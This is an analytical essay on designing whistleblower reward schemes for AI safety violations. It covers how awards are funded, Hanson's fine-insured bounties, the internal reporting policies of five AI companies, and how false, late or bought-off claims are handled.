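Beri and Baker note that auditors and others who already have good reason to look for violations may need smaller rewards, so the rules need not treat everyone alike. They also warn that introducing very large fines and rewards all at once could turn companies against other regulation, and that companies might cite a generous bounty scheme as a reason to refuse audits. They suggest it may be better to start with a few laws and add more later. A cautious legislature could do the same with the share, guaranteeing 30% at first with the power to go higher. A wide range such as 10–50% would be less useful, since an insider who doubts the agency's generosity will plan on the lowest figure.

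### Where the money could come from

Paying the reward from **a share of the fine** costs taxpayers nothing, but as the fraud programmes show, the money can come late or not at all. This works well when the fine is large, as in the EU, but poorly when it is small, as in California.

A standing fund lets an agency pay an award without waiting for money from that particular case, but the fund can run short. The CFTC could add money from fines to its fund only while the balance was below $100 million, according to GAO (2013), the US Congress's audit office. Anything the CFTC collected while the fund was full went to the Treasury, so a run of large fines could add little to the fund for paying the resulting awards.

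By 2021 the CFTC's whistleblower fund was close to running out, although the programme had helped bring in nearly $1 billion in sanctions and had awarded just over $120 million. According to National Law Review's *Senators Introduce Bill to Rescue CFTC Whistleblower Program*, the agency had paused its review of some claims that could have emptied the fund. The fund also paid for the whistleblower office, so one very large award could have left the office without a budget. Senators proposed raising the fund's cap to $150 million and moving the office's expenses into a separate account.

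Congress responded with temporary fixes from 2021, according to the law firm site whistleblower.law. One was an account that could pay the office's expenses when awards had left the fund short. OpenOMB's *Expenses, Customer Protection Fund* lists almost $19 million in the account and an expiry date of 30 January 2026. The CFTC Office of Inspector General (2026) named that expiry as one of the agency's main management challenges for the year. The fund itself had recovered to $212.7 million by September 2025, but the ten awards the CFTC announced a year later would have used about 70% of that.

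The CFTC may not consider the fund's balance when it sets an award, a rule worth copying because it prevents the agency from paying a whistleblower less when money is tight. But the agency can still delay a decision, as it did in 2021. An AI fund would need a separate, permanent budget for its staff, and a cap high enough to cover several of the largest awards it might owe. It would also need money at the start, because AI regulators have collected few fines. If ten developers each paid $3 million a year, for example, the fund could pay one award of $21 million a year and still have $9 million for staff and smaller payments.

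**Fixed sums.** A fund could also pay the fixed sums suggested earlier for reports that lead to a correction but no fine. These sums could be fairly small if the fund paid them quickly. Suppose the fund paid $500,000 within a year, the engineer had free legal help, and the chance of payment was 60% because the regulator only had to confirm that the test was missing. The promise would be worth about $286,000 on the day of the report, the same as a $3 million award under the assumptions of the main example. The fund could later deduct this payment from the engineer's share of any fine.

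**Money from the company.** Ganz and Koch want the law to state explicitly that an employee who suffers retaliation can recover lost equity. Courts might already allow this, but an engineer would prefer not to be the first to find out. Equity is about half of an Anthropic engineer's pay, so a reliable right to recover it would remove a large part of the loss that an award has to cover. The company that retaliated would pay for that part, though the engineer would still have to win a case first. A bounty offered by the company would have the same conflict of interest as a bug bounty.

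Philanthropic donors can act without waiting for a legislature, and they can pay early. Koch's organisation, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, offers defence grants and connects insiders with lawyers, some of whom work for free. In the main example, free legal help alone lowers the necessary award from $21.3 million to $12.8 million. Funding this help is probably the cheapest improvement a donor can make, since a few hundred thousand dollars could pay for advice to many people, including those who learn from a lawyer that they have nothing to report.

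A more ambitious proposal, made after the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements, is for donors to replace half the money that AI whistleblowers lose. Someone who lost $1 million in equity would receive $500,000. If the engineer in the main example could be sure of this, the necessary award would fall by $5.3 million, so each dollar from the donor would replace more than ten dollars of uncertain award. The half that whistleblowers still lost would also be a sign that they were sincere. The same proposal includes an annual prize of perhaps $100,000 for integrity in AI, with investigators to check each candidate's story. A prize that size might honour people who had already spoken, but few people would risk $2 million for a chance to win it.

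Replacing losses is difficult because shares in a private company have no daily market price, and a donor would have to judge whether the person lost the shares because of the report. Protection against losses can also encourage false reports. In one version of his experiment, Wallmeier guaranteed that employees who reported a manager would not lose money, whether or not the report was true. This protection increased honest reports and reduced embezzlement, but it also increased false reports. A donor should therefore pay only after an independent lawyer or technical expert has found the report credible, a standard lower than proof but high enough to exclude invented reports.

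No single source of money can meet all of a whistleblower's needs. Donors can pay for lawyers now, and a public fund can pay modest sums quickly, but only a share of a large fine is likely to make up for the loss of a career.

### Fine-insured bounties

Robin Hanson's fine-insured bounties are a more radical answer to the question of who pays. He described the scheme in Overcoming Bias' *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, a post on his blog, as a replacement for most of the criminal justice system:

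1. The law requires everyone to hold insurance that would cover a large fine, of at least a few million dollars.
2. The legislature sets a fine and a bounty for each offence.
3. Private bounty hunters collect evidence and try to prove the offence in court.
4. If they succeed, the insurer pays the fine and the bounty hunter receives the bounty.
5. Insurers try to avoid such losses by watching their clients, restricting what they do or charging risky ones more.

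Hanson's main aim is to stop the authorities from ignoring offences, including their own. If the police decline to act, anyone else can collect the bounty. This could also help if a government did not want to punish an AI company whose models it used.

In Hanson's own version, the bounty is usually smaller than the fine. In *Bounty Hunter Blackmail*, on Overcoming Bias, he suggests setting the fine at the harm done by one more offence, divided by the chance of catching it, plus the cost of enforcement. Bounty hunters would compete until they spent about as much on investigations as they earned in bounties. If the bounty were nearly as large as the fine, most of the harm from the offence would come from the effort to catch it, and it might be better to make the act legal. But when the bounty is smaller than the fine, an insurer could pay a bounty hunter to keep quiet.

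In the skipped-test example, the scheme would require the AI company to hold insurance before it could train or release a frontier model. The insurer would want to see the test results, since it would have to pay if they did not exist. If the company skipped the test anyway, the engineer could go to court or sell the evidence to a professional bounty hunter. Selling would solve much of the problem with uncertain awards, because a hunter with many cases could wait five years for a 20% chance of $21.3 million and, after setting aside 40% for legal costs, pay the engineer about $2 million immediately. But the engineer could be sued for selling the company's internal records, because the trade-secret immunity described earlier would not cover the sale.

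Some advocates want to go further and use these bounties to deter people from advancing AI at all. Under one proposal, the state would fine anyone who does so and give the money to whoever reports them. Buying a large number of AI chips could also raise a person's insurance premium. A legislature could adopt the payment scheme for safety violations without accepting the proposal's ban on this kind of research.

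The most obvious objection is that many offenders could not pay a large fine and nobody would want to insure them. Extinction Bounties, a website that promotes the idea, replies that insurers would act as private regulators. They would charge careful clients little and refuse reckless ones, and bounty hunters could investigate those who were refused. This is plausible for offences such as dangerous driving, where insurers can learn from millions of past claims, but less so for frontier AI, which has few developers and almost no record of fines. Insurers might refuse to cover any of these developers, and compulsory insurance would then amount to a ban.

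Insurance also makes the fine a weaker deterrent unless the insurer watches the company closely. One reader of Hanson's blog objected that some people would treat the premium as a cost of doing business. A company that had already paid its premium could skip a test and leave the insurer to pay the fine. Insurers could limit this by making the company pay the first part of any fine, or by refusing to pay if the company had lied to them. But if insurers could refuse, the fine might again go unpaid, so the law would have to make the insurer pay first and recover the money from the company afterwards.

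The hardest problem is choosing the fine. Suppose an AI catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage, and the chance of catching a skipped test is 50%. Leaving out enforcement costs, Hanson's formula gives very different fines depending on how likely the skipped test is to lead to the catastrophe:

| Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | $1 million | $2 million |
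| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | $200 million |
| 1 in 100 | $10 billion | $20 billion |

Informed people could defend any of these probabilities, and there is no record of past catastrophes to show which is right. The lowest fine would fund an award far too small for the engineer in the main example, and the highest would be more than most insurers could pay. Hanson warns that his system would make badly chosen penalties more harmful, because bounty hunters would enforce all of them. Another of his readers argued similarly that a profit motive would multiply whatever injustice the courts already produced.

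A legislature could avoid most of this guesswork by setting the fine as a percentage of revenue, as the EU does, and making it high enough that skipping a test is unprofitable. It could still adopt Hanson's insurance requirement for smaller developers. A company with $5 billion in revenue can pay a $71 million fine itself, but a start-up that has spent all its money on computing power may have nothing left for a regulator to collect or a whistleblower to share. Requiring the start-up to hold insurance or post a bond before it trained a frontier model would make the promise of an award believable.

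## How a bounty changes reporting inside the company

An engineer who learns that managers skipped a safety test can tell the company, a regulator or both. The company can usually act sooner, since it could run the test the next morning, while a regulator would first have to decide whether to open a case. Companies therefore object that an outside award gives staff a reason to bypass the people who could fix the problem fastest. Supporters of awards reply that managers listen more carefully to an internal report when ignoring it could lead to a fine.

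When the SEC was writing the rules for its whistleblower award programme, business groups wanted it to deny awards to anyone who had not reported internally first. The SEC refused in 2011 because some employees had good reason to distrust their company's channels. Instead, it wrote rules that let people report internally first without losing their claim to an award.

### Whether outside awards empty internal channels

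Most people who win SEC awards reported the problem to their employer before going to the SEC. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) puts the share at 75% of successful cases in 2021. An older study by the National Whistleblower Center, which campaigns for whistleblowers, found that almost 90% of employees who filed qui tam suits between 2007 and 2010 had first reported internally.

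These figures show that people often report internally even when an outside award is available, but not how many more would have done so without the award. They also leave out everyone whose employer fixed the problem, because those people had less reason to go to the government.

Surveys from before and after the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 are a more direct test. The Ethics Resource Center, a US non-profit, regularly asked several thousand employees whether they had seen misconduct at work and reported it. Of those who had seen misconduct, 63% reported it in 2009, 65% in 2011 and 63% in 2013. Nearly all who reported it told someone inside the company first, so there is no sign that internal reporting collapsed. But the survey counted everything from bullying to false accounts, and most of that could never earn an SEC award, so a fall in internal reports of securities fraud could easily be hidden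 in the total. The survey is also weak evidence about awards of $20 million or more, and the rewards that end internal reporting in Iwasaki's model are very large.

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020), the largest study of internal reports, analysed nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies, supplied by a firm that runs internal reporting systems. Companies whose staff used the system more had fewer material lawsuits and paid less to settle them. In a 2018 article for managers, Stubben and Welch reported that a one-standard-deviation increase in use was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlements over three years. According to the FCPA Compliance Report's *Advantages of a Whistleblower Hotline*, companies with heavier use also had fewer whistleblower reports to regulators.

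A high number of internal reports is therefore not a sign of a bad company. Stubben and Welch read it as a sign that managers are trying to deal with problems early. Some executives take the opposite view. In an article published by NAVEX Global (2018), which sells hotline services, compliance officers described leadership teams that wanted no reports at all, which a company can achieve by not telling anyone that its reporting system exists.

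The study doesn't prove that more reports cause fewer lawsuits, since a well-run company may both encourage reports and break fewer rules. But it suggests that companies could keep more reports inside by running a channel that people want to use, which is awkward for those that oppose outside awards. Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower Hotlines* quotes the study as finding that companies that are growing rapidly or have weak governance are less likely to use their reporting systems actively. This is worrying for AI because the leading developers are growing very rapidly.

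Reports made through an internal channel also have to lead to consequences for misconduct. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory experiment on systems that punish misconduct mildly and hesitantly, as is usual in practice according to its abstract. Such a system can give the false impression that the company follows the rules.

Supporters of awards have some evidence that outside pressure makes companies respond. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), advice to companies from the law firm Debevoise, warns that Justice Department incentives encourage people to report outside the company quickly. It recommends fast, well-documented internal investigations and training on whistleblower protections. Companies may ignore this advice, but lawyers would have less reason to give it if nobody outside were paying for reports.

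Internal reporting may also be more dangerous than going outside the company. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) cites research by Stephen Kohn and others that internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Whether that means they face a higher risk depends on how many whistleblowers report internally. If 75% do, and they suffer 90% of the retaliation, their risk is three times that of people who go straight outside, but if 90% do, the risk is the same. A higher risk is plausible, since a company can't retaliate against someone it doesn't know about.

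### Rules that join the two channels

Under a first-reporter rule, an engineer who waits for the company to respond could lose the award to a colleague. Suppose the promise of an award is worth $2 million to the engineer, and there is a 10% chance that a colleague will reach the regulator first while the company investigates. Waiting then costs the engineer $200,000 in expected value.

The SEC removes this disadvantage. If an employee reports internally and gives the SEC the same information within 120 days, the SEC treats the information as having arrived on the date of the internal report. If the company investigates and passes its findings to the SEC, the employee also gets credit for whatever the company found. This credit would be especially useful in AI, because an engineer who reports a missing test may have no safe way to copy the records, but the company's investigators can collect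 them lawfully.

The SEC can also pay a higher percentage to someone who used the internal system, and a lower one to someone who interfered with it. In practice this matters only for large awards, since the SEC normally pays the full 30% on smaller ones. To encourage internal reports in smaller cases, an AI scheme would need to pay a separate fixed sum for them.

Under SEC rules, as in the chip-smuggling bill, compliance officers and internal auditors generally can't claim an award until 120 days after telling senior people at the company. The SEC makes exceptions, for instance if the company is obstructing an investigation.

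The Justice Department's pilot programme also keeps a whistleblower's place for 120 days after an internal report, and it gives the company the same period to disclose the matter to prosecutors. A company that does so, cooperates and corrects the problem can still qualify for a decision not to prosecute, even if the whistleblower went to prosecutors first. Managers who receive an internal report therefore know that they have four months to disclose the matter to prosecutors, and that the employee may already have reported it to them.

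An AI regulator could copy this by reducing the fine for a company that promptly discloses a skipped test and runs it. But a smaller fine would mean a smaller award for the engineer whose internal report led to the disclosure. The regulator should therefore calculate the award from the fine before the reduction. If it waives the fine entirely, it should still pay the fixed sum proposed earlier for a report that leads to a correction.

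None of these rules protects the engineer from being fired during the wait. Paul Somers, a vice-president at a company that owns data centres, told senior managers about suspected securities violations, and the company fired him before he had told the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court held unanimously that he could not sue for retaliation under Dodd–Frank, because the Act defines a whistleblower as someone who has given information to the SEC. The SEC has since changed its rules to require a written report before the retaliation happens.

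An older law, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, protects internal reports of securities fraud. But it mainly covers companies with publicly traded shares, such as Google's parent company and Meta, and an employee must complain to the Labor Department within 180 days. Dodd–Frank lets people go directly to court and win double back pay. The SEC's award rules encourage employees to report to the company first, but the strongest protection against retaliation goes only to those who have already told the SEC.

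### A timeline for the skipped test

Suppose a private AI developer in California falsely tells investors that it has tested whether its new model can help with biological weapons. The false statement could make this a case for the SEC. In this example, the company has the same internal deadlines for reports of misconduct as OpenAI.

| Date | Event | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | Company tells investors that it has run the test | Possible securities violation |
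| 11 January | Engineer reports internally | Both 120-day windows open |
| 13 January | Company acknowledges the report | None on the engineer's rights |
| 1 February | Company releases the model | The chance to test before release has gone |
| 10 February | Company owes the engineer an update | None on the engineer's rights |
| 1 March | A colleague reports to the SEC | Colleague's claim dates from 1 March |
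| 15 March | Engineer reports to the SEC in writing | Claim dates from 11 January, and Dodd–Frank protection begins |
| 11 May | Both windows close | Last day for the engineer to keep the January date, and for the company to disclose to prosecutors |

The engineer keeps priority over the colleague but has no Dodd–Frank protection for nine weeks. California's section 1102.5 covers internal reports of illegal conduct, so the engineer has some protection, but someone in a state with weaker laws might have none. The engineer could avoid the gap by also writing to the SEC on 11 January. This would not reduce the award, and the company could still run the test before release.

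The timeline also shows that 120 days is too long to wait on a safety problem. The company released the model nine days before its update was due, and every deadline in the table would have allowed this. An AI scheme could keep the 120-day window for awards but require a much faster response when a report concerns an upcoming release. For example, it could require the company to produce the test result or notify the regulator within five working days, and to hold the release in the meantime. The scheme should also protect internal reports from the first day.

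### Internal channels at five AI companies

California's SB 53 already requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to report catastrophic risks and violations of the Act. According to AIWI, developers must also send monthly updates to the person who reported, report quarterly to officers and directors, and give employees a yearly notice of their rights. The table shows what was known about five companies' reporting channels by mid-2026. It draws on OpenAI's policy, AIWI's account of Anthropic's policy and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on safety.

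| Company | What it publishes | Who receives reports | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy, revised January 2026 | Compliance team, among others | Yes, with two-way messages |
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its safety framework, but not its general whistleblowing policy | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report concerns that officer | Yes, through NAVEX |
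| Google DeepMind | Google's Code of Conduct, but no separate policy | Several channels in the Code | No two-way system that the Institute could confirm |
| Meta | Code of Conduct, but not its whistleblower policy | Under a planned AI procedure, a governance team, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk | Yes, under the planned procedure |
| xAI | No policy | Not public | Not public |

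None of these companies appears to pay for internal reports. xAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it had a policy but kept it private.

The Institute scored each company's policy out of 10 on 29 items, giving no points where it found no information. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. The differences among the top three mean little. The Institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way reporting, although OpenAI's policy provides for it. Full marks on that item would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6. All five companies scored zero for measuring how well their reporting systems work, so outsiders can't tell whether staff use them.

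Under its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI investigates reports of misconduct. It acknowledges them within two working days and normally gives an update within 30 days. For a report of an "AI safety concern", it reviews whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation, and the policy sets no deadline for it. A skipped test could fall into either category, because the policy lists intentional violations of AI safety policy as misconduct and breaches of OpenAI's safety framework as safety concerns. An engineer would do better to describe the skipped test as an intentional violation and ask for an investigation.

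OpenAI's policy also lets staff go to a government body at any time without telling the company, and it lists the California attorney general's hotline. AIWI judged the policy the most comprehensive whistleblowing policy published by any frontier AI company, and found that OpenAI had fully or partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations on the previous version. But the policy offers no appeal and no separate route for complaints about senior leaders. It also does not promise the monthly updates that SB 53 requires, though OpenAI may provide them in practice.

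At Anthropic, the report goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety framework and so should understand the report, but who might also have approved the release. Meta's planned procedure has a similar weakness, because the chief AI officer would eventually see a report that the AI division had skipped a test. Anthropic has at least committed to monitoring and reviewing compliance with its policy, which AIWI describes as a first among frontier AI companies.

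A good written policy is of little use if staff don't trust it. The Institute suggests that companies run an anonymous survey and aim to have at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. None of the five appears to have published results from such a survey, so the public evidence about trust comes mostly from disputes.

In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak, wrote in a published letter to the company that its messages about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. OpenAI replied that they had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute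 over AI risks* quotes Korbak as writing that the reason he was given was how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate an incident. He said that talking to METR was his job.

Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) treats the dismissals as a warning about self-policing. The dismissals also show a gap in OpenAI's policy, which protects reports to government bodies but does not mention independent evaluators. The Institute gave OpenAI no points for protecting reports to outside AI safety bodies, and gave Anthropic and Google full marks. Employees who work with evaluators every day may not know what they are forbidden to tell them.

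In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that hardly anyone could prove that such a dismissal was retaliation. SB 53 helps a little. Once a covered employee has shown a violation, the company must prove that it had independent, legitimate reasons for what it did, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*.

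### Contracts and shares that keep people quiet

A company can discourage reports without punishing anyone. It can tell fewer people about a violation, as discussed earlier, or it can make those who know believe that they may not speak. Three cases show how the SEC has used Rule 21F-17 against the second tactic:

- In 2015 the engineering company KBR paid $130,000. It had threatened to discipline witnesses in internal investigations who discussed them without the legal department's approval.
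- In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid $225,000. It had let departing staff report to the government but made them give up any award.
- In 2024 J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million over agreements that stopped clients from volunteering information to the SEC.

The Monolith case is the most relevant to a bounty because it shows that an agreement can look harmless by allowing reporting, yet take away the money meant to encourage it. It also shows that the rule covers private companies, which include several AI developers. But the first two penalties would be trivial for a leading AI company and are below the $1 million needed for an SEC award, so an employee who reported such an agreement might earn nothing.

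Rule 21F-17 protects only communication with the SEC about possible securities violations. An engineer whose contract forbade contact with the EU's AI Office would need some other protection. A law creating an AI bounty should therefore include its own version of the rule, void any promise by employees to give up an award, and require companies to tell current and former staff that such promises have no effect.

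Companies can restrict criticism as well as the disclosure of secrets. Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, with a $50,000 penalty for each breach. The Institute acknowledged that Meta's written policies were reasonable but argued that enforcing its agreement with Wynn-Williams undermined them. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that the laws could expose trade secrets. When AIWI asked AI companies to publish their policies, one sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

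Owning shares may do more than any contract to discourage employees from reporting. *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (2016), by Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal, found that US companies accused of misreporting their finances granted more stock options to ordinary employees while the misreporting was going on. Among the companies that misreported, those that granted more options were more likely to avoid a whistleblower's allegation.

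Options could keep employees quiet because they lose some or all of their value if the share price falls, and employees usually lose unvested ones when they leave. The study can't show that managers intended this, since a company with an inflated share price might grant options because they are a cheap way to pay people. The sample also contains only companies that were caught. Still, the link between larger grants and fewer allegations is what one would expect if options kept employees quiet, whatever managers intended.

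The same could happen with shares in an AI company. If an engineer holds $2 million in shares and expects a scandal to cut the company's value by 5%, reporting would cost them $100,000 even if nobody retaliates. Colleagues with similar holdings would lose about as much, which gives them a reason to resent the report. A quiet internal correction would probably not affect the share price. Owning shares may therefore push people towards internal channels as well as towards silence, so the quality of those channels matters more.

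### A bounty paid by the company

A company could use this preference by paying for internal reports itself. It could check its own records the same day and pay without waiting for a fine or proving a violation in court. It could also pay for warnings about dangers that break no law, which a government scheme would struggle to do. The engineer would not need a lawyer to collect the reward or have to take confidential files out of the building.

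A company's own rewards could be modest. If it promised $50,000 within a month and the engineer saw a 60% chance of receiving it, the promise would be worth about $30,000, slightly more than the $28,000 calculated earlier for a $300,000 award from California.

The danger is that the company would pay for the report and then bury it. In the earlier example, where four people had the test records and 36 others knew or suspected, the chance of an outside claim was about 27%. If the fine were $50 million, the company's expected loss would be $13.5 million. Suppose it paid each of the four record-holders $500,000 for an "internal report" and a promise of secrecy. If all four kept the promise, the chance of a claim would fall to about 10% and the expected loss to about $5 million. The company would have spent $2 million to cut its expected loss by more than $8 million, and it still would not have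 run the test.

A regulator should therefore allow company bounties only under conditions that make them useless for this purpose:

- The payment comes with no secrecy agreement, and accepting it does not reduce any outside award.
- The company publishes a fixed scale of payments in advance, so that it can't offer more for a report that threatens it more.
- A board committee or outside administrator decides on payment, and can pay people without revealing their names to managers.
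- The company sends the regulator a quarterly list of paid reports, with the date on which it corrected each problem.
- If the company has not corrected a problem by a set deadline, the administrator sends the report to the regulator.

The quarterly list would add little work, because SB 53 already requires a similar report to directors. The fixed deadline is more demanding, and some companies would prefer not to offer a bounty. A regulator could encourage them to offer one by reducing fines for companies that paid for a report, corrected the problem and disclosed it on time. Managers' bonuses should not depend on the number of reports, since a manager with a target of zero could meet it by persuading people not to report.

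## Handling false, late and bought-off claims, and judging whether the scheme works

A bounty can fail even if insiders trust it. Some claims will be wrong, some people will wait to report a real violation until the reward is larger, and a company may pay others not to report.

### False and mistaken claims

In Givati's model, false reports weaken deterrence only when they succeed, so the many invented reports that opponents of bounties often warn about would not weaken it if reviewers rejected them all. Suppose the fine for skipping a safety test is $50 million, and a company that skips the test has a 30% chance of being fined. If a company that runs the test is never fined, skipping has an expected cost of $15 million. But if false reports give the company that runs the test a 10% chance of being fined, it faces an expected fine of $5 million, and skipping adds only $10 million. A company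 that would save $12 million by skipping the test would then skip it.

A larger reward could restore the deterrent, but it would also expose innocent companies to more accusations, so better reviewers are the safer remedy.

The number of false reports still matters because people have to read them. Beri and Baker cite criticism that the SEC has only 30–50 people to sift tens of thousands of tips a year. When most tips are false, even careful reviewers with a low error rate can make many mistakes.

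Suppose an AI regulator receives 200 tips in a year, of which 10 are true. Its reviewers accept 80% of the true tips and 5% of the false ones. On average they accept 8 true tips and 9.5 false ones, so only about 46% of the accepted tips are true, even though the reviewers judge about 94% of all tips correctly.

| Change to the example | True tips accepted | False tips accepted | Share of accepted tips that are true |
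|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 9.5 | 46% |
| Reviewers accept 95% of true tips | 9.5 | 9.5 | 50% |
| Reviewers wrongly accept only 1% of the others | 8 | 1.9 | 81% |
| A second, independent review of accepted tips | 6.4 | 0.5 | 93% |
| 2,000 tips, of which 10 are true | 8 | 99.5 | 7% |

Rejecting more false tips helps much more than catching more true ones. A second review also works well, but it rejects some true tips. The case in the last row is a real danger now that anyone can use AI to write a plausible report in minutes.

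Technical staff could cut the 5% error rate because many false tips will be honest mistakes. An engineer might not find a test result because another team ran the test under a different name or on an earlier version of the model. Someone who has run such tests would know to check for both. The claim form should ask for the model version, the release date, who would normally have run the test and where the results should be. The regulator could then ask the company for that one record. If acceptance only opens an inquiry, a company that ran the test can end the matter by producing the result.

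The SEC made one award for every 560 tips in fiscal 2025, but this ratio is not a good estimate of the share of tips that were true. Most of the awards were for tips from earlier years, and a true tip earns nothing if the sanction is too small, the SEC already knew, or it chose not to bring a case.

The SEC can permanently bar anyone who files three or more frivolous applications for awards. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *False Narratives Around False Whistleblower Reporting* found only five bans up to August 2024, including one for a person who had filed more than 1,600 applications. The SEC barred another five people in fiscal 2025. The law firm has an interest in playing down frivolous claims, and the SEC barred these people for baseless requests for money, not for inventing violations. In a more useful study of the False Claims Act by Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), larger rewards did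 not lower the quality of suits. Whistleblowers filed 6.9% more suits, and the share that the government joined rose by 3.2%.

Penalties for lying also help, but they have to increase with the award. Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017), in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, model an employee who wins a reward if a claim succeeds and pays a penalty if it fails. If the award is $10 million and 5% of false claims succeed, a former employee with no career left to damage would expect to gain $500,000 from a false claim. The penalty would have to be worth at least $526,000 to offset this. Few people could pay that much, so Buccirossi and colleagues conclude that large rewards need criminal penalties for fabrication. If only 1% of false claims succeeded, a penalty of about $101,000 would be enough.

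In the model, greater accuracy in judging claims is the only change that always helps. A larger reward encourages false claims as well as true ones, while a heavier penalty for false claims or a stricter standard of proof discourages both. If the standard is too strict, nobody reports and the company always breaks the law.

The penalty should apply only to people who knew that their claim was false. Otherwise, an engineer who was 90% sure that a test never happened might keep quiet. Beri and Baker suggest an advice body that would tell unsure insiders whether they had reasonable cause to report. The AI Whistleblower Initiative already runs a private version called Third Opinion. According to Ganz and Koch, it lets insiders put questions anonymously to independent experts without revealing confidential information. For example, an engineer could ask whether a missing file normally means that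 the test was never run.

### Late claims

An insider may earn more by letting a violation continue. In the earlier California example, an engineer who reported one skipped test could receive $300,000. If the engineer waited six months and the company skipped another test, the award could be $600,000.

A first-reporter rule makes waiting risky, but it does little to discourage waiting when few people know about the violation. In this example, the engineer gains on average by waiting if the chance that nobody else reports first is above 50%. If 11 colleagues know and each has a 1% chance of reporting within the six months, the chance that none of them does is 90%, so the engineer gains by waiting. If 100 colleagues know, the chance is 37%, and the engineer does better on average by reporting immediately.

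A deadline works for a group of any size, but a strict one would exclude people who were afraid or unsure. A one-year deadline could have excluded up to a third of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample.

The SEC reduces awards for unreasonable delay. It did so eight times in fiscal 2025, up from three the year before, according to the law firm Outten & Golden. These cuts show that some people report late, but not that they delay to earn more. Shipowners accuse crews of holding back evidence until they reach a US port, though many sailors first meet an inspector there. Nobody appears to have measured how often whistleblowers wait for a larger award.

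An AI scheme could remove the gain from waiting by counting only violations that happened before the insider knew enough to report, or within 60 days afterwards. The engineer would then get $300,000 whether or not the company skipped another test six months later, and by waiting would risk losing the award to a colleague. The regulator would have to decide when the engineer knew enough, but could often do so from dated messages and test records. An insider who could show that they waited because of a threat should keep the full award.

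The scheme should also pay more for a report made before the model's release than for one made afterwards. Robin Hanson suggests on Overcoming Bias that a bounty could rise with the time since the offence, so that easy cases earn little and hard ones earn more. This makes sense for a professional investigator who starts with no evidence, but it would pay an insider who already has the evidence to wait.

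### Bought silence

Whenever the fine is larger than the award, the company and the insider can both gain by keeping the violation secret. Extinction Bounties' *The Catches* gives the example of a lab that secretly trains a dangerous model. The fine would be $50 million, of which the insider could claim $10 million. If the lab offers $15 million for silence, it saves $35 million and the insider gets $5 million more than the award.

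In practice, buying an insider's silence could be much cheaper. Suppose the award is 30% of the $50 million fine, or $15 million. Under the assumptions of the earlier award calculation, including a 20% chance of payment, the award would be worth only about $1.4 million to the insider on the day of the report. If the company also puts its chance of paying the fine at 20%, its expected loss is $10 million. It could offer the insider $3 million, more than double what the award is worth to them, and still reduce its expected loss by $7 million.

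Hanson points out on Overcoming Bias that buying a whistleblower's silence is risky for the buyer. Someone else may have the same evidence, or the seller may sell it twice. The seller might also be bluffing and recording the conversation to get proof of guilt. Since the seller can always come back for more money, the buyer would want to spread the payments over time. These risks lower the price of silence but don't make a deal impossible.

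Hanson's main remedy is to ban these deals and most contact between bounty hunters and the insurers who would pay the fines. A hunter who saw an offence coming could then no longer warn the insurer, and might wait for it to happen and collect the bounty. Hanson accepts this drawback because he expects insurers to watch their own clients. He would also lower the fine for offenders who quickly turn themselves in, which makes confessing more attractive compared with buying silence.

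Hanson worries less about amateurs who come across evidence by chance, because they don't spend large sums looking for offences. For AI they are the greater worry, because they would usually be employees with the only copy of the evidence, and it is impossible to ban contact between employees and their own company.

Raising the award does not stop companies from buying silence either. In Buccirossi and colleagues' model, a company can use its internal reporting system to find out who knows about a violation and then pay them to keep quiet. If making the deal costs nothing, true claims succeed 80% of the time, and the penalty for a failed claim equals the award, the award would have to exceed $67 million to stop a company from buying silence to avoid a $50 million fine. But an award larger than the fine would invite people to stage violations. Buccirossi and colleagues conclude that the law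 should not require people to report internally first.

The better approach is to make bought silence unreliable. The law should void any agreement to withhold a claim, and let an insider who accepted the company's money still report and collect the award. An insider who demanded money should lose the award, or the rule would encourage blackmail. Paying for silence should also carry its own fine, large enough that reporting the offer could earn an award. Silence is also harder to buy when there are more witnesses. If 12 people know about a skipped test and each wants $3 million, buying their silence would cost $36 million, and any one of them could still report it.

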